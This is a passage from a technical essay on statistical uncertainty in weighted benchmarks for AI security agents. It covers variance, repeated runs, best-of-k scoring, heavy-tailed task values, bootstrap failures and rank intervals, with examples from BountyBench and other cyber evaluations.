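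> Var(*T*) = *w₁*²*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *w₂*²*p₂*(1 − *p₂*) + … + *wₙ*²*pₙ*(1 − *pₙ*)

The weighted share is the total divided by the combined value of all tasks, so its variance is Var(*T*) divided by that value squared. If every task has the same success probability *p*, the weights collapse into the effective number of tasks, *N*:

> Var(*S*) = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*w₁*² + … + *wₙ*²) / (*w₁* + … + *wₙ*)² = *p*(1 − *p*) / *N*

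The standard error of a score is the square root of this variance. On the invented benchmark, *N* is about 3.8, so if *p* is 0.5, the weighted share has a standard error of about 26 percentage points. For the unweighted success rate, the denominator is 40 tasks and the standard error is about 8 points.

Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the $15,000 task. If Model B solves it in half its runs, that task alone gives its total a standard deviation of $7,500. With its other results unchanged, Model B earns either $6,400 or $21,400, both far from the average of $13,900. Model A's total of $10,800 lies between those two totals, so Model B ranks above Model A in half its runs and below it in the other half.

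Averaging over several runs reduces the uncertainty, especially when evaluators concentrate the runs on the valuable tasks. Suppose they make 200 attempts in total and *p* is 0.5 for every task. With five attempts at each task, the average weighted share has a standard error of 11.4 points. If they instead divide the attempts in proportion to value, the large task gets 100, each medium task six or seven, and each small task one or two. The standard error falls to about 3.5 points, the same as for an unweighted score with 200 attempts. This makes the measurement on these 40 tasks more precise but adds no information about other large tasks.

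### How much do security agents vary?

The variance is largest when *p* is 0.5 and vanishes as *p* approaches 0 or 1, so run-to-run variation depends on how many tasks an agent solves only some of the time. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) measured this variation for an agent that reads the patch for a Linux kernel flaw and tries to write an input that triggers the flaw. The agent triggered 56 of 100 flaws in one run and 52 in a later run with identical settings, but it triggered 11 of them only in the earlier run and 7 only in the later one.

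If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, two runs disagree on it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so half the rate of disagreement estimates the average of *p*(1 − *p*). For this agent, the estimate is 0.09, well below the 0.25 of an agent with an even chance of solving every task, so it must solve most of these tasks either nearly always or nearly never.

If tasks of every value were that predictable on average, the standard error on the invented benchmark would be about 15 points instead of 26. But that figure is an average, and the error for a given agent depends mostly on the $15,000 task. It is about 3 points if the agent's result on that task never changes, and at least 25 if the agent solves it half the time.

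*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) provides a more direct measurement. Erdem ran each of four older models 100 times against one deliberately vulnerable machine. A run was a full success if the agent exploited all three of the machine's weak services. The last column below applies each model's success rate to a hypothetical $15,000 task.

| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | 95% interval for the success rate | Standard deviation on a $15,000 task |
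|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 77% to 91% | $5,400 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 51% to 70% | $7,300 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 46% to 65% | $7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 18% to 34% | $6,500 |

Even with 100 runs, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Results also may not be independent. An overload at Anthropic's servers caused all 39 of Claude's failures by cutting the runs short. A similar outage during a benchmark could make a model fail many tasks at once, and the formula above would then understate the variance.

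Most evaluations use far fewer runs. In April 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported 6 of 10 for a newer version. The 95% intervals for the success rates are roughly 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time. If the full attack were one task in a weighted benchmark, the uncertainty in its success rate would be multiplied by the task's value. AISI also records how many steps each attempt completes, which gives more information per run.

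Real differences are also hard to confirm with few runs. Conde and colleagues ran each of their penetration-testing setups three times and found that PentAGI beat Strix, another open-source agent, by about 12 points on a combined measure of accuracy and coverage when both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was more than twice the typical spread between runs, but its p-value was 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They rightly warn against treating such a result as evidence of no difference.

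When an agent searches freely for flaws, the number it finds can vary much less between runs than which flaws it finds. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans with one small model, which together produced 243 distinct findings. Only 56 appeared in every scan, and 55 appeared in just one. A typical scan contained 55% of the 243. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compares the confirmed flaws that each model found in two runs. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of the flaws found in either run were found in both. Two runs that find the same number of flaws can have very different total values if only one finds the most valuable flaw.

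Repeatability also depends on the model and the setup. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells security software, ran each configuration five times. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort matched 25 of the reference flaws and found all 25 every time, while the less consistent Claude Sonnet configurations repeated 29 of 36. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave fully consistent results across three repeats, although Gemini came close. *AgentLens* (2026) reports seven or eight confirmed flaws in each of five runs, but all five used the same audit plan, which removes one source of variation.

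An agent with a perfect record may also be somewhat unreliable. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), two of the three models succeeded in all 18 of their runs. An agent that fails 15% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 18. On a $15,000 task, that failure rate gives the value earned in a single run a standard deviation of about $5,400.

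In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. The variation persisted even when they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero.

### Counting the best of several attempts

Some benchmarks give credit if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the probability of credit is

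> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

BountyBench allows up to three attempts and SCONE-bench takes the best of eight, which changes the chance of success considerably:

| Chance per attempt | One attempt | Best of three | Best of eight |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 94% |
| 60% | 60% | 94% | 99.9% |

Scores from models given different numbers of attempts are therefore not comparable. A model with a 30% chance per attempt at the $15,000 task earns $4,500 from it on average with one attempt, about $9,900 with three and about $14,100 with eight. Going from three attempts to eight adds more than $4,000, or 14% of the invented benchmark's total value, without any change in ability. With eight attempts, this model also earns more from the task on average than a model with a 60% chance per attempt that gets only one.

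Extra attempts don't always make a score more stable. For the task with a 30% chance of success, the standard deviation falls from about $6,900 with one attempt to $3,500 with the best of eight. For a task with a 5% chance, it rises from $3,300 to $7,100, because a result that was nearly always a failure becomes much less predictable.

Evaluators can't correct for unequal attempts by putting the average success rate into the formula. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks with one attempt. If it had the same chance on every task, it would have solved 88% with five attempts. But it solved 52.9%, because extra attempts rarely help on tasks that the agent almost never solves. The Linux agent in *Patch-to-PoC* solved 63 of the 100 flaws in at least one of its two runs, while equal chances would predict about 79. It solved only one of the remaining 37 in further attempts.

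Evaluators can still fairly compare models that had different numbers of attempts if they keep the result of each attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard estimate of a model's chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts at a task. If the model succeeded in *c* of *m* attempts, the estimate is the fraction of possible groups of *k* attempts, drawn from those *m*, that contain at least one success. For a model with two successes in eight attempts, 36 of the 56 possible groups of three contain at least one, so its best-of-three estimate is 64%. Multiplying each task's estimate by the task's value and adding the results gives a weighted total at three attempts, which is comparable with the total of a model that had only three.

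Giving each model the same number of attempts does not make a comparison fair if one model can spend longer on each attempt. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* finds that each doubling of compute raises performance by roughly the same amount. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) runs every model five times on each task, including those in its cyber benchmarks, and examines the effect of the compute budget separately.

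Pooling runs can also make agents that produce many false reports look better than they are. When Conde and colleagues combined the findings of three runs, Strix nearly doubled the share of known flaws it found and remained fairly precise, but PentAGI accumulated so many false reports that one of its accuracy scores fell below its single-run average. The team's severity score ignores false reports, so adding a run never lowers it.

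### Drawing new tasks

Suppose a benchmark's *n* tasks are a random sample from a large population, and the model's chance of success averages *p* but varies from task to task. The variance of the unweighted success rate is then *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides this kind of variance into two parts:

> *p*(1 − *p*) = variance of the success chances across tasks + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

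Repeated runs can reduce the run-to-run variation, which is the average on the right, but not the variance across tasks. For the Linux agent, the total variance is about 0.25, of which 0.09 is run-to-run variation and 0.16 comes from differences between tasks. Even unlimited reruns on the same 100 flaws would therefore lower the standard error for generalizing to new flaws only from about 5 points to 4.

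In a weighted benchmark, new tasks also have new values. If a task's value is unrelated to the model's chance of solving it, the variance of the weighted share on a large benchmark is approximately

> (*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) × E[*w*²] / E[*w*]²

where E[…] is the average over the population. Unequal values therefore multiply the variance by E[*w*²] / E[*w*]². For a lognormal whose logarithm has mean *m* and standard deviation σ, E[*w*] is e^(*m* + σ²/2) and E[*w*²] is e^(2*m* + 2σ²). Dividing the second by the square of the first cancels *m* and leaves e^(σ²), so only the spread of the values matters.

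| Standard deviation of the log value (σ) | Loss of precision | Tasks needed to match 40 equal ones |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (equal values) | 1 | 40 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 109 |
| 2 | 55 | about 2,200 |
| 2.4 | 317 | about 12,700 |

When σ is 2, about two-thirds of values lie within a factor of 7.4 of the median. Real values can vary even more. In Bundi's list of cryptocurrency thefts, the mean is almost 18 times the median, which implies a σ of about 2.4 if the values are lognormal. At that σ, matching the precision of 40 equally weighted tasks would take more than ten times the 1,075 thefts on the list.

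A dollar total is even less certain than a share, because the amount available varies as well as the fraction that the model earns. Each task contributes *w* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so the variance of the total, relative to the square of its expected value, is

> (E[*w*²] / (*p* × E[*w*]²) − 1) / *n*

With 40 tasks, σ of 2 and *p* of 0.5, the standard error is about 164% of the expected total, compared with 16% when all tasks have equal value. Reducing the 164% to 16% would take about 4,300 tasks.

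A single sample of 40 tasks usually gives little sign of this. Forty values at evenly spaced percentiles of the same lognormal have an effective number of about 5. The long-run formula gives less than 1, which is impossible for any actual list of values. The difference comes from rare, very large values that are absent from most samples of 40 but account for much of the variance across samples.

If values follow a power law with a tail exponent α below 2, E[*w*²] is infinite, and so is the variance of the dollar total. The weighted share has a finite variance because it can't leave the range from 0 to 1, but the usual square-root rule, by which four times as many tasks halve the standard error, no longer holds. When α is between 1 and 2, the typical error of the share shrinks in proportion to

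> 1 / *n*^(1 − 1/α)

If the tail index is 1.33, as Bundi estimates for lending thefts, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of tasks, so halving the error takes 16 times as many tasks.

When α is below 1, adding tasks eventually stops reducing the standard error. The average of 1/*N* settles at 1 − α, which is 0.47 for Bundi's bridge estimate of 0.53. A model with a 50% success rate would then have a standard error of about 34 points with either a thousand tasks or a million. Because contracts hold limited money, the square-root rule would apply again on a large enough benchmark, but only after it included many thefts near that limit.

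All these calculations assume that the evaluators draw tasks independently. BountyBench's 40 vulnerabilities come from only 25 systems, and a model that understands one system's code may do well on several of that system's vulnerabilities. Miller shows how to adjust for such groups. In his examples from tests of language models, the adjusted standard error was up to three times as large as the unadjusted one.

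### The difference between two models

Separate error bars are a poor way to compare models that attempted the same tasks. In *MobileCybench*, the 95% intervals for all five agents overlap, even those of the best agent (26% to 52%) and the worst (11% to 33%). Yet the 18-point gap between those two is about twice its standard error of 9 points, which is roughly the conventional threshold for a significant difference. Comparing results task by task could be more precise, because models tend to succeed on the same tasks.

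This comparison uses the **paired difference**. For each task, let *δᵢ* = *wᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*), the task's contribution to the lead *D*. For new tasks of the same kind, Miller's formula for paired differences gives an estimated variance of

> Var(*D*) = (*n* / (*n* − 1)) × (*δ₁*² + *δ₂*² + … + *δₙ*² − *D*²/*n*)

*δ* is zero on every task where the models agree, so the sum of squares contains only the squared values of the tasks where they disagree. The most valuable of these tasks can account for most of the sum.

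Suppose Model A in the invented benchmark solved every small and medium task that Model B solved. The models then disagree on 15 tasks, with A solving 12 small and two medium ones and B solving the large one. B leads by $10,600, but the standard error is about $15,200, so the lead is only 0.7 standard errors. On the unweighted score, A leads by 13 tasks with a standard error of 3.3, a lead of almost four standard errors. The results are therefore strong evidence that A solves more tasks of this kind, but very weak evidence that B earns more money.

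The formula also implies that if removing one task in the leave-one-out check reverses a ranking, the lead is smaller than one standard error. That task's value must be greater than the lead, *D*, so the sum of squares and the estimated variance are both greater than *D*². This applies to the custom Claude 3.7 agent's $6,865 lead over GPT-4.1 in BountyBench's Patch ranking, and to the $270 gap between the two Codex agents, which has a standard error of about $390.

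For repeated runs on the same tasks, the variance of the lead is instead

> *w₁*²(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *q₁*(1 − *q₁*)) + … + *wₙ*²(*pₙ*(1 − *pₙ*) + *qₙ*(1 − *qₙ*))

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the two models' success probabilities. A task on which one model always succeeds and the other always fails adds nothing here, since the disagreement will recur in every run. One run per model can't distinguish such a task from a lucky success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from programming in which one configuration led another by 0.054, with a single task contributing an advantage of 0.300. Without repeated runs, there was no way to tell whether that advantage would recur.

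Wang finds that on unweighted benchmarks, run-to-run variation usually contributes more to the uncertainty of a paired difference than task sampling does, so averaging repeated runs is very effective. On a 164-question coding test, comparing models question by question and averaging each model's results over repeated runs reduced the smallest detectable gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Wang's data contain no dollar-weighted scores, and heavy-tailed values could easily make task sampling the larger source of uncertainty.

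Pairing also helps much less when the models disagree on the most valuable task. In the invented benchmark, treating the two totals as unrelated gives the lead a standard error of about $15,100, and pairing does not reduce it. If both models had solved the large task, pairing would have reduced the standard error from about $21,100 to $1,400, and Model A would have led by $4,400, or about three standard errors. That small standard error would be partly due to chance, because the next 40 tasks might include a $15,000 one that only Model B can solve.

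## When do bootstrap confidence intervals work, and when do they fail?

A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for a score. If evaluators computed 95% intervals for many benchmarks drawn from the same source, about 95% of them should contain the true value. The simplest intervals extend about two standard errors either side of the score, which assumes that its errors follow a bell curve. The **bootstrap** estimates uncertainty without that assumption, by recomputing the score on many samples drawn with replacement from the observed data. It works well for success rates on reasonably large benchmarks, but it can fail badly when one task accounts for most of the total score.

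### Resampling tasks

To compare two models that attempted the same 40 tasks, an evaluator can:

1. Draw 40 tasks at random, returning each one before the next draw, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
2. Look up both models' recorded results on each drawn task. A task drawn twice counts twice for both models.
3. Compute both totals and the difference between them.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times.
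5. Sort the 10,000 differences. The middle 95% of them form the interval, and the share above zero is how often the first model leads.

The second step keeps the models paired on the same tasks. If the evaluator drew tasks separately for each model, one might get an easier set, and the interval would include differences that can't arise when both attempt the same tasks. *Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark about recovering research ideas from bibliographies, recomputes both methods' averages on the same resampled papers. It then takes their ratio within each resample, which is safer than dividing the ends of two separate intervals. A weighted share also needs to be computed within each resample, because its denominator changes each time.

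*Reconstruction* cites textbook guidance that 1,000 to 2,000 resamples are usually enough. With 10,000 resamples, the random error in a lead frequency is at most about half a percentage point. More resamples reduce only this error and add no information about tasks outside the benchmark.

The bootstrap works well for the unweighted score on the invented benchmark. Suppose again that Model A solved every small and medium task that Model B solved. Model A leads by 13 tasks, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 19, and stays ahead in practically every resample. The models' results differ on 15 tasks, and no single task has much effect on the lead.

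### The missing task

The weighted total behaves very differently. Each draw has a 1 in 40 chance of picking the $15,000 task, so the chance that a resample omits it is (39/40)⁴⁰, or about 36%. The number of copies largely determines Model B's total:

| Copies of the $15,000 task | Share of resamples | Model A's average total | Model B's average total | Leader |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 36.3% | $11,100 | $6,600 | A |
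| 1 | 37.3% | $10,800 | $21,400 | B |
| 2 | 18.6% | $10,500 | $36,200 | B |
| 3 | 6.0% | $10,200 | $51,100 | B |
| 4 or more | 1.7% | $9,900 | $69,000 | B |

Model B's totals form separate clusters about $15,000 apart. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a lead of about $6,800 for Model A to a lead of about $42,400 for Model B. The interval doesn't show the gaps between clusters. For example, a Model B lead of less than $5,000 lies well inside the interval, but almost no resample produces one.

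Model B leads in 64% of resamples because that is how often a resample includes the large task. This doesn't mean that Model B has a 64% chance of being the better model. On a larger benchmark, a single task would appear in close to 63% of resamples, so a lead frequency near 63% can be a sign that a ranking depends on one task.

The upper end of the interval is no more informative. It comes from resamples that contain three copies of the same $15,000 task, so Model B succeeds and Model A fails on all three. The models might not get the same results on three different $15,000 tasks. No resample can contain a task worth more than $15,000, even though the next 40 real tasks could easily include one worth $100,000.

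### Runs, projects and models

What a bootstrap interval measures depends on what the evaluator resamples. To estimate how much a score on these tasks would change if the models tried again, the evaluator keeps every task and resamples the runs within it. To estimate how much the score would change with new tasks, the evaluator resamples whole tasks, each with all its runs.

*Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020), a paper on measuring software speed, describes resampling at each level of repeated measurements and contrasts it with a naive method that pools all measurements. On a benchmark with five runs of each of 40 tasks, pooling would treat the results as 200 separate tasks. If every run of a task gave the same result, the pooled standard error would be too small by a factor of about 2.2.

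Evaluators can also resample too much. Each task's average already includes random variation from its runs, so resampling tasks accounts for that variation. Resampling the runs as well counts it nearly twice if there are many runs per task. Resampling runs is appropriate only when the interval is for a fixed set of tasks.

Resampling runs also requires several runs of each task. If a model solved a task in its only run, every resample counts that task as solved, even though the 95% confidence interval for the success probability extends down to 2.5%. Even with three runs, resampling reproduces on average only two-thirds of the true variance between runs.

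When several tasks come from the same software project, the bootstrap needs another layer of resampling. The evaluator first draws projects with replacement, then draws tasks with replacement within each chosen project. Tasks from the same project then tend to enter or leave a resample together, as they would if someone built a new benchmark from different projects.

Some benchmarks state what they resample. *PaintBench* (2026), which tests image editing, treats its list of tasks as fixed and resamples the problems within each task, so it warns that its intervals don't show how scores would change with different tasks. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools, resamples its 14 held-out tasks to get leaderboard intervals that reflect the choice of tasks. For the correlation between two of its scores, it resamples the models instead, so those intervals reflect the choice of models.

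### Two published bootstraps

Zhang and colleagues used the two-layer method for BountyBench. They resampled its 25 software projects, then the bounties within each one, and repeated this 10,000 times. They reported intervals only for the success rates.

The same resamples would make the dollar totals very unstable. MLflow supplies four of the 40 vulnerabilities, including mlflow 0, the most valuable. In one draw of a project, the chance of choosing MLflow and then including mlflow 0 among its four resampled bounties is

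> (1/25) × (1 − (3/4)⁴) ≈ 2.7%

With 25 draws, about 50% of two-layer resamples omit mlflow 0, the task that holds about half the Patch value and keeps the custom Claude 3.7 agent in fourth place. If evaluators resampled the 40 tasks directly, 36% would omit it. The higher rate isn't a flaw in the two-layer method, because a benchmark built from other projects could easily have left out MLflow.

Zhang and colleagues treat each agent's result after up to three attempts as one outcome, and attribute all randomness to the choice of projects and bounties. Their intervals still include some of the luck in those attempts, because it affected which successes were recorded. But we can't tell from the data how much an agent's score would change if it attempted the same tasks again.

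Xiao and colleagues instead computed the 90% band for the trend in SCONE-bench revenue by bootstrapping over pairs, each consisting of a model and its total revenue. A resample may omit Claude Opus 4.5 or include it twice, but whenever the model appears, its total includes the $3.5 million from FPC. The band therefore reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of models.

A bootstrap over contracts would recompute every model's total before fitting the trend. With 20 contracts, about 36% of resamples would omit FPC, leaving Opus 4.5 with roughly $0.2 million. If the $5,000 at the start of the trend came from one contract, that model's total would be zero in about 36% of resamples. The chart uses a logarithmic scale, and zero has no logarithm. Dropping those resamples would bias the trend, while replacing zero with a small number would make the growth rate depend on the number chosen.

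### When the variance is infinite

A bigger benchmark doesn't solve the problem of the missing task if task values are heavy-tailed enough. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that the ordinary bootstrap of an average can fail however large the sample becomes. The theorem covers independent values with infinite variance whose average, suitably scaled, converges to a stable law. Power laws with a tail exponent below 2 meet this condition.

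When the variance is finite, the bootstrap distribution approaches the same bell curve for nearly every large sample. In Athreya's infinite-variance case, it approaches a random distribution whose shape depends on the sample. Two evaluators could each draw a million tasks from the same source and get bootstrap distributions with different shapes, and neither would reliably match the real uncertainty.

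Whether the bootstrap works depends on how much the largest values contribute to the total spread. In a large sample, a resample omits the largest value about 37% of the time, includes it once about as often, and includes it more than once the rest of the time. These percentages stay the same as the sample grows. If the variance is finite, the largest value's share of the total spread eventually becomes too small for the number of copies to matter, but if the variance is infinite, the number of copies matters however large the sample is. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2011) describe the bootstrap distribution in the infinite-variance case as dominated by the sample extremes.

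*On the Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* (Knight, 1989) gave a second proof of Athreya's result. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proved that even a very mild form of the bootstrap needs a finite variance to work with probability 1. Randomly flipping the sign of each value's deviation from the average, instead of redrawing values, doesn't automatically help, because this variant also has a random limit when the variance is infinite (*Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests*, 2025).

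These results apply to dollar totals and average dollar values. Success rates and severity points have upper limits, so their variances are finite. A lognormal distribution also has a finite variance, as do theft amounts once they are capped at the funds a contract holds. But a finite variance only guarantees that the bootstrap works with enough tasks, and that may be far more than any benchmark has.

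### How often intervals contain the true value

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Researchers can measure it by simulation, because they choose the true value and can generate as many datasets as they need. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) did this in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* for language-model tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the bell-curve formula.

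One simulation used 100 true success rates and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each test size. On small tests, both the bell-curve intervals and the bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the bell-curve formula contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals for the F-score also contained the true value too rarely, even though the bootstrap might seem the natural choice for a score that isn't a simple average.

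Bootstrap intervals fail most clearly when an agent solves nothing. The custom GPT-4.1 agent found none of BountyBench's 40 Detect vulnerabilities, so every resample gives a success rate of 0% and the interval has zero width. A bootstrap interval for dollar value would also run from $0 to $0, even though one of the missed vulnerabilities was worth $30,485. For success rates, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, which gives 0% to 8.8% here. They also recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, which gives an upper limit of 8.6%.

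The opposite error can occur with one success. Zhang and colleagues call an agent's success rate statistically significant only if its bootstrap interval lies above zero. The custom Gemini 2.5 agent's interval for Detect includes zero because many resamples omit its only success. But one verified success proves that the agent can sometimes succeed. The Wilson interval for one success out of 40 is 0.4% to 12.9%, which excludes zero.

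Bowyer and colleagues found that only their Bayesian methods had close to the intended coverage for grouped questions and for paired comparisons on small tests. They avoid giving a minimum number of questions for the simpler formula to be safe, because it depends on the data. Their simulations count every question equally, so they don't show how well these methods work for weighted totals.

Coverage can be much worse with unequal values. Suppose one in 40 tasks in a large population is worth $15,000 and the others are like the small and medium tasks in the invented benchmark. The true average is $750. About 36% of random 40-task benchmarks contain no large task. In those, the average is about $385 and the upper end of the bootstrap interval is typically near $490, so coverage can't be much above 64%. An evaluator with one of these benchmarks couldn't tell from its data that large tasks exist.

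The next table applies the same idea to continuous distributions. It assumes that an agent solves every task, so the only uncertainty comes from which tasks the benchmark contains. It gives new approximations of how often a nominal 95% bootstrap interval contains the true average value. These are calculated from the largest value in each sample, not from a full simulation, and could be off by several percentage points.

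| Distribution of task values | Coverage with 40 tasks | Coverage with 400 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | about 90% | about 95% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | about 70% | just over 80% |
| Power law, tail exponent 1.33 | just under 60% | about 65% |
| Power law, tail exponent 1 or less | 0% | 0% |

In nearly all the misses, the whole interval lies below the true average because the sample lacks very large values. In the last row the true average is infinite, so no finite interval can contain it. Coverage would usually be worse for an agent that solves only some tasks, because fewer tasks contribute to its total.

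Using ten times as many tasks improves the interval's coverage considerably when task values are lognormal, but hardly at all when they follow the power law. An evaluator can rarely tell from 40 values which distribution they came from, and so can't tell whether a published 95% interval has nearly 95% coverage or closer to 60%.

### Smaller resamples and fitted tails

One remedy is the *m*-out-of-*n* bootstrap, in which each resample draws *m* tasks from a benchmark of *n*, with *m* smaller than *n*. Arcones notes that Athreya considered it as a way to correct the failure. The theory requires *m* to grow with *n* while becoming an ever smaller fraction of it. The largest observed value then appears in few resamples, so the results depend less on how large that value happened to be.

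An average of *m* tasks varies more than an average of *n*, so the evaluator has to shrink the resampled deviations before using them for the full benchmark. For a finite variance, the factor is the square root of *m*/*n*. For a power law with an exponent α between 1 and 2, it is

> (*m* / *n*)^(1 − 1/α)

With resamples of 10 from 40 tasks, the correction factor is 0.5 if the variance is finite and 0.71 if the tail exponent α is 1.33, which makes the interval 42% wider. The correction therefore depends on α, which can't be estimated well from 40 tasks.

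Smaller resamples have drawbacks even when the exponent is known. *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* warns that such methods give much wider intervals than the ordinary bootstrap because they remove the influence of the sample's extremes. On the invented benchmark, a resample of 10 tasks would omit the $15,000 task 78% of the time. The method's guarantees apply to large samples, and it can't supply rare tasks missing from a 40-task benchmark.

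Another approach is a semiparametric bootstrap, which combines the observed data with a fitted model of the tail so that resamples can include values larger than any observed. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) uses this in place of the ordinary bootstrap. It suits a list of a thousand thefts better than a benchmark of 40 tasks, because a tail estimated from four tasks could have almost any exponent.

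A fitted tail can generate a $100,000 task, but comparing models also requires an assumption about which models would solve it. Model B solved the only large task in the benchmark. If the evaluator assumes that it would solve other large tasks too, the interval will favour Model B. If the evaluator assumes that both models have the same chance on large tasks, the interval will favour neither. With so little data on large tasks, this assumption could decide the result.

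### Intervals for ranks

A bootstrap can also produce intervals for ranks. The evaluator ranks the models in every resample and reports the range of ranks each model usually gets. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) shows that this method is unreliable when scores are tied or nearly tied, even if the scores are normally distributed. This problem is separate from heavy tails, and a weighted benchmark can have both.

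If five models are equally good, each is equally likely to finish in any place, so a model's rank averages 3 and has a variance of 2. But one model might, by luck, score one standard error above the others. The bootstrap resamples from the observed scores, so that luck carries over into every resample. Hall and Miller calculate that the lucky model's rank in the resamples would average 1.95, with a variance of 1.4. The bootstrap would therefore make the model look better and more consistent than it is.

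If two models are equally good and the difference between their scores follows a bell curve, the share of resamples in which the first model leads is equally likely to be any number from 0% to 100%. So in about one benchmark in ten, one of the two models will lead in at least 95% of resamples.

Hall and Miller recommend smaller resamples here too, and propose a way to choose *m* from the data. In a simulation with 1,000 observations and two groups of five tied scores, resamples of 300 came closer to the correct distribution of ranks than resamples of 1,000. Hall and Miller also ranked 75 schools in the Australian state of New South Wales by exam results. The ordinary 95% intervals averaged more than 14 places, and resamples about a third of the original size made them 58% longer. The widest interval covered 81% of the possible places.

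Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, take a different route. They start with intervals for the differences between scores, made wide enough that all of them are likely to be correct together. To find the possible ranks of one model, they count the models that are clearly better and the models that are clearly worse. If *p* models are in the ranking, the interval runs from

> (number clearly better) + 1 to *p* − (number clearly worse)

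If two of eight models are clearly better than a given model and three are clearly worse, that model ranks between third and fifth. The method can also give intervals that together cover every model's rank, or list every model that could plausibly be among the best few. Its general form assumes that the scores' errors roughly follow a bell curve, so its intervals are not reliable when one task dominates the totals. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) avoids that assumption for polls in which each person picks one party, and its intervals are valid at any sample size.

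These methods compare differences because separate intervals can overlap even when one model is clearly better. If two scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart. But a gap of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the 5% level if the scores are independent, and a gap of 2 is significant if the models' results have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks.

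In BountyBench, Zhang and colleagues treat two success rates as significantly different only when their intervals don't overlap, a rule they acknowledge is conservative. On Patch tasks, the intervals for Claude Code and the custom Claude 3.7 agent barely overlap, so the difference isn't significant under this rule. But Claude Code patched 12 vulnerabilities that the custom agent didn't, and the reverse happened only once. If the agents were equally good, each of those 13 tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time.

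The same test can compare Claude Code with every other agent. These are new calculations from the published per-task results:

| Other agent | Patched only by Claude Code | Patched only by the other agent | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 4 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 3 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Custom Claude 3.7 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| Custom GPT-4.1 | 15 | 0 | Below 0.001 |
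| Custom DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 1 | Below 0.001 |
| Custom Gemini 2.5 | 18 | 1 | Below 0.001 |
| Custom o3-high | 21 | 0 | Below 0.001 |

The five differences from the custom agents remain significant after the Holm correction, which adjusts for making several comparisons. No agent is clearly better than Claude Code and five are clearly worse, so its rank by success rate is between first and third. The overlap rule would have put it between first and fourth. The p-values are somewhat too small because they treat vulnerabilities in the same project as independent, but most of the splits are very uneven.

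The test can't give a rank interval for dollar totals because it counts the tasks that favour each agent without weighting them by value. In the invented benchmark, 14 of the 15 disagreements favour Model A, which gives a p-value of about 0.001, but Model B's weighted total is almost twice Model A's.

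## Which scores should be reported, and how should they be read?

Evaluators should report both the success rate, which measures breadth across the listed tasks, and the weighted score, which measures how much of the tasks' value the model captured. The success rate is the chance that the model solved a task picked at random from the benchmark. When the weighted score is expressed as a share of the benchmark's total value, it is the chance that a dollar picked at random from that total belongs to a task the model solved.

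An unweighted score still depends on what the evaluators count. EVMbench's Exploit mode groups its 24 flaws into 16 tasks and gives partial credit for taking some of the funds. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 11.0 points and GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort scored 9.9. But GPT-5.3-Codex fully passed seven tasks and Gemini 3 Pro five, so counting completed tasks instead of points reverses their order.

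Dollar totals can be ambiguous too. Zhang and colleagues report that their eight agents completed $69,508 worth of Patch tasks in BountyBench. That figure includes a bounty once for every agent that earned it. Counting each bounty only once gives $14,793.50.

### When the two scores agree or conflict

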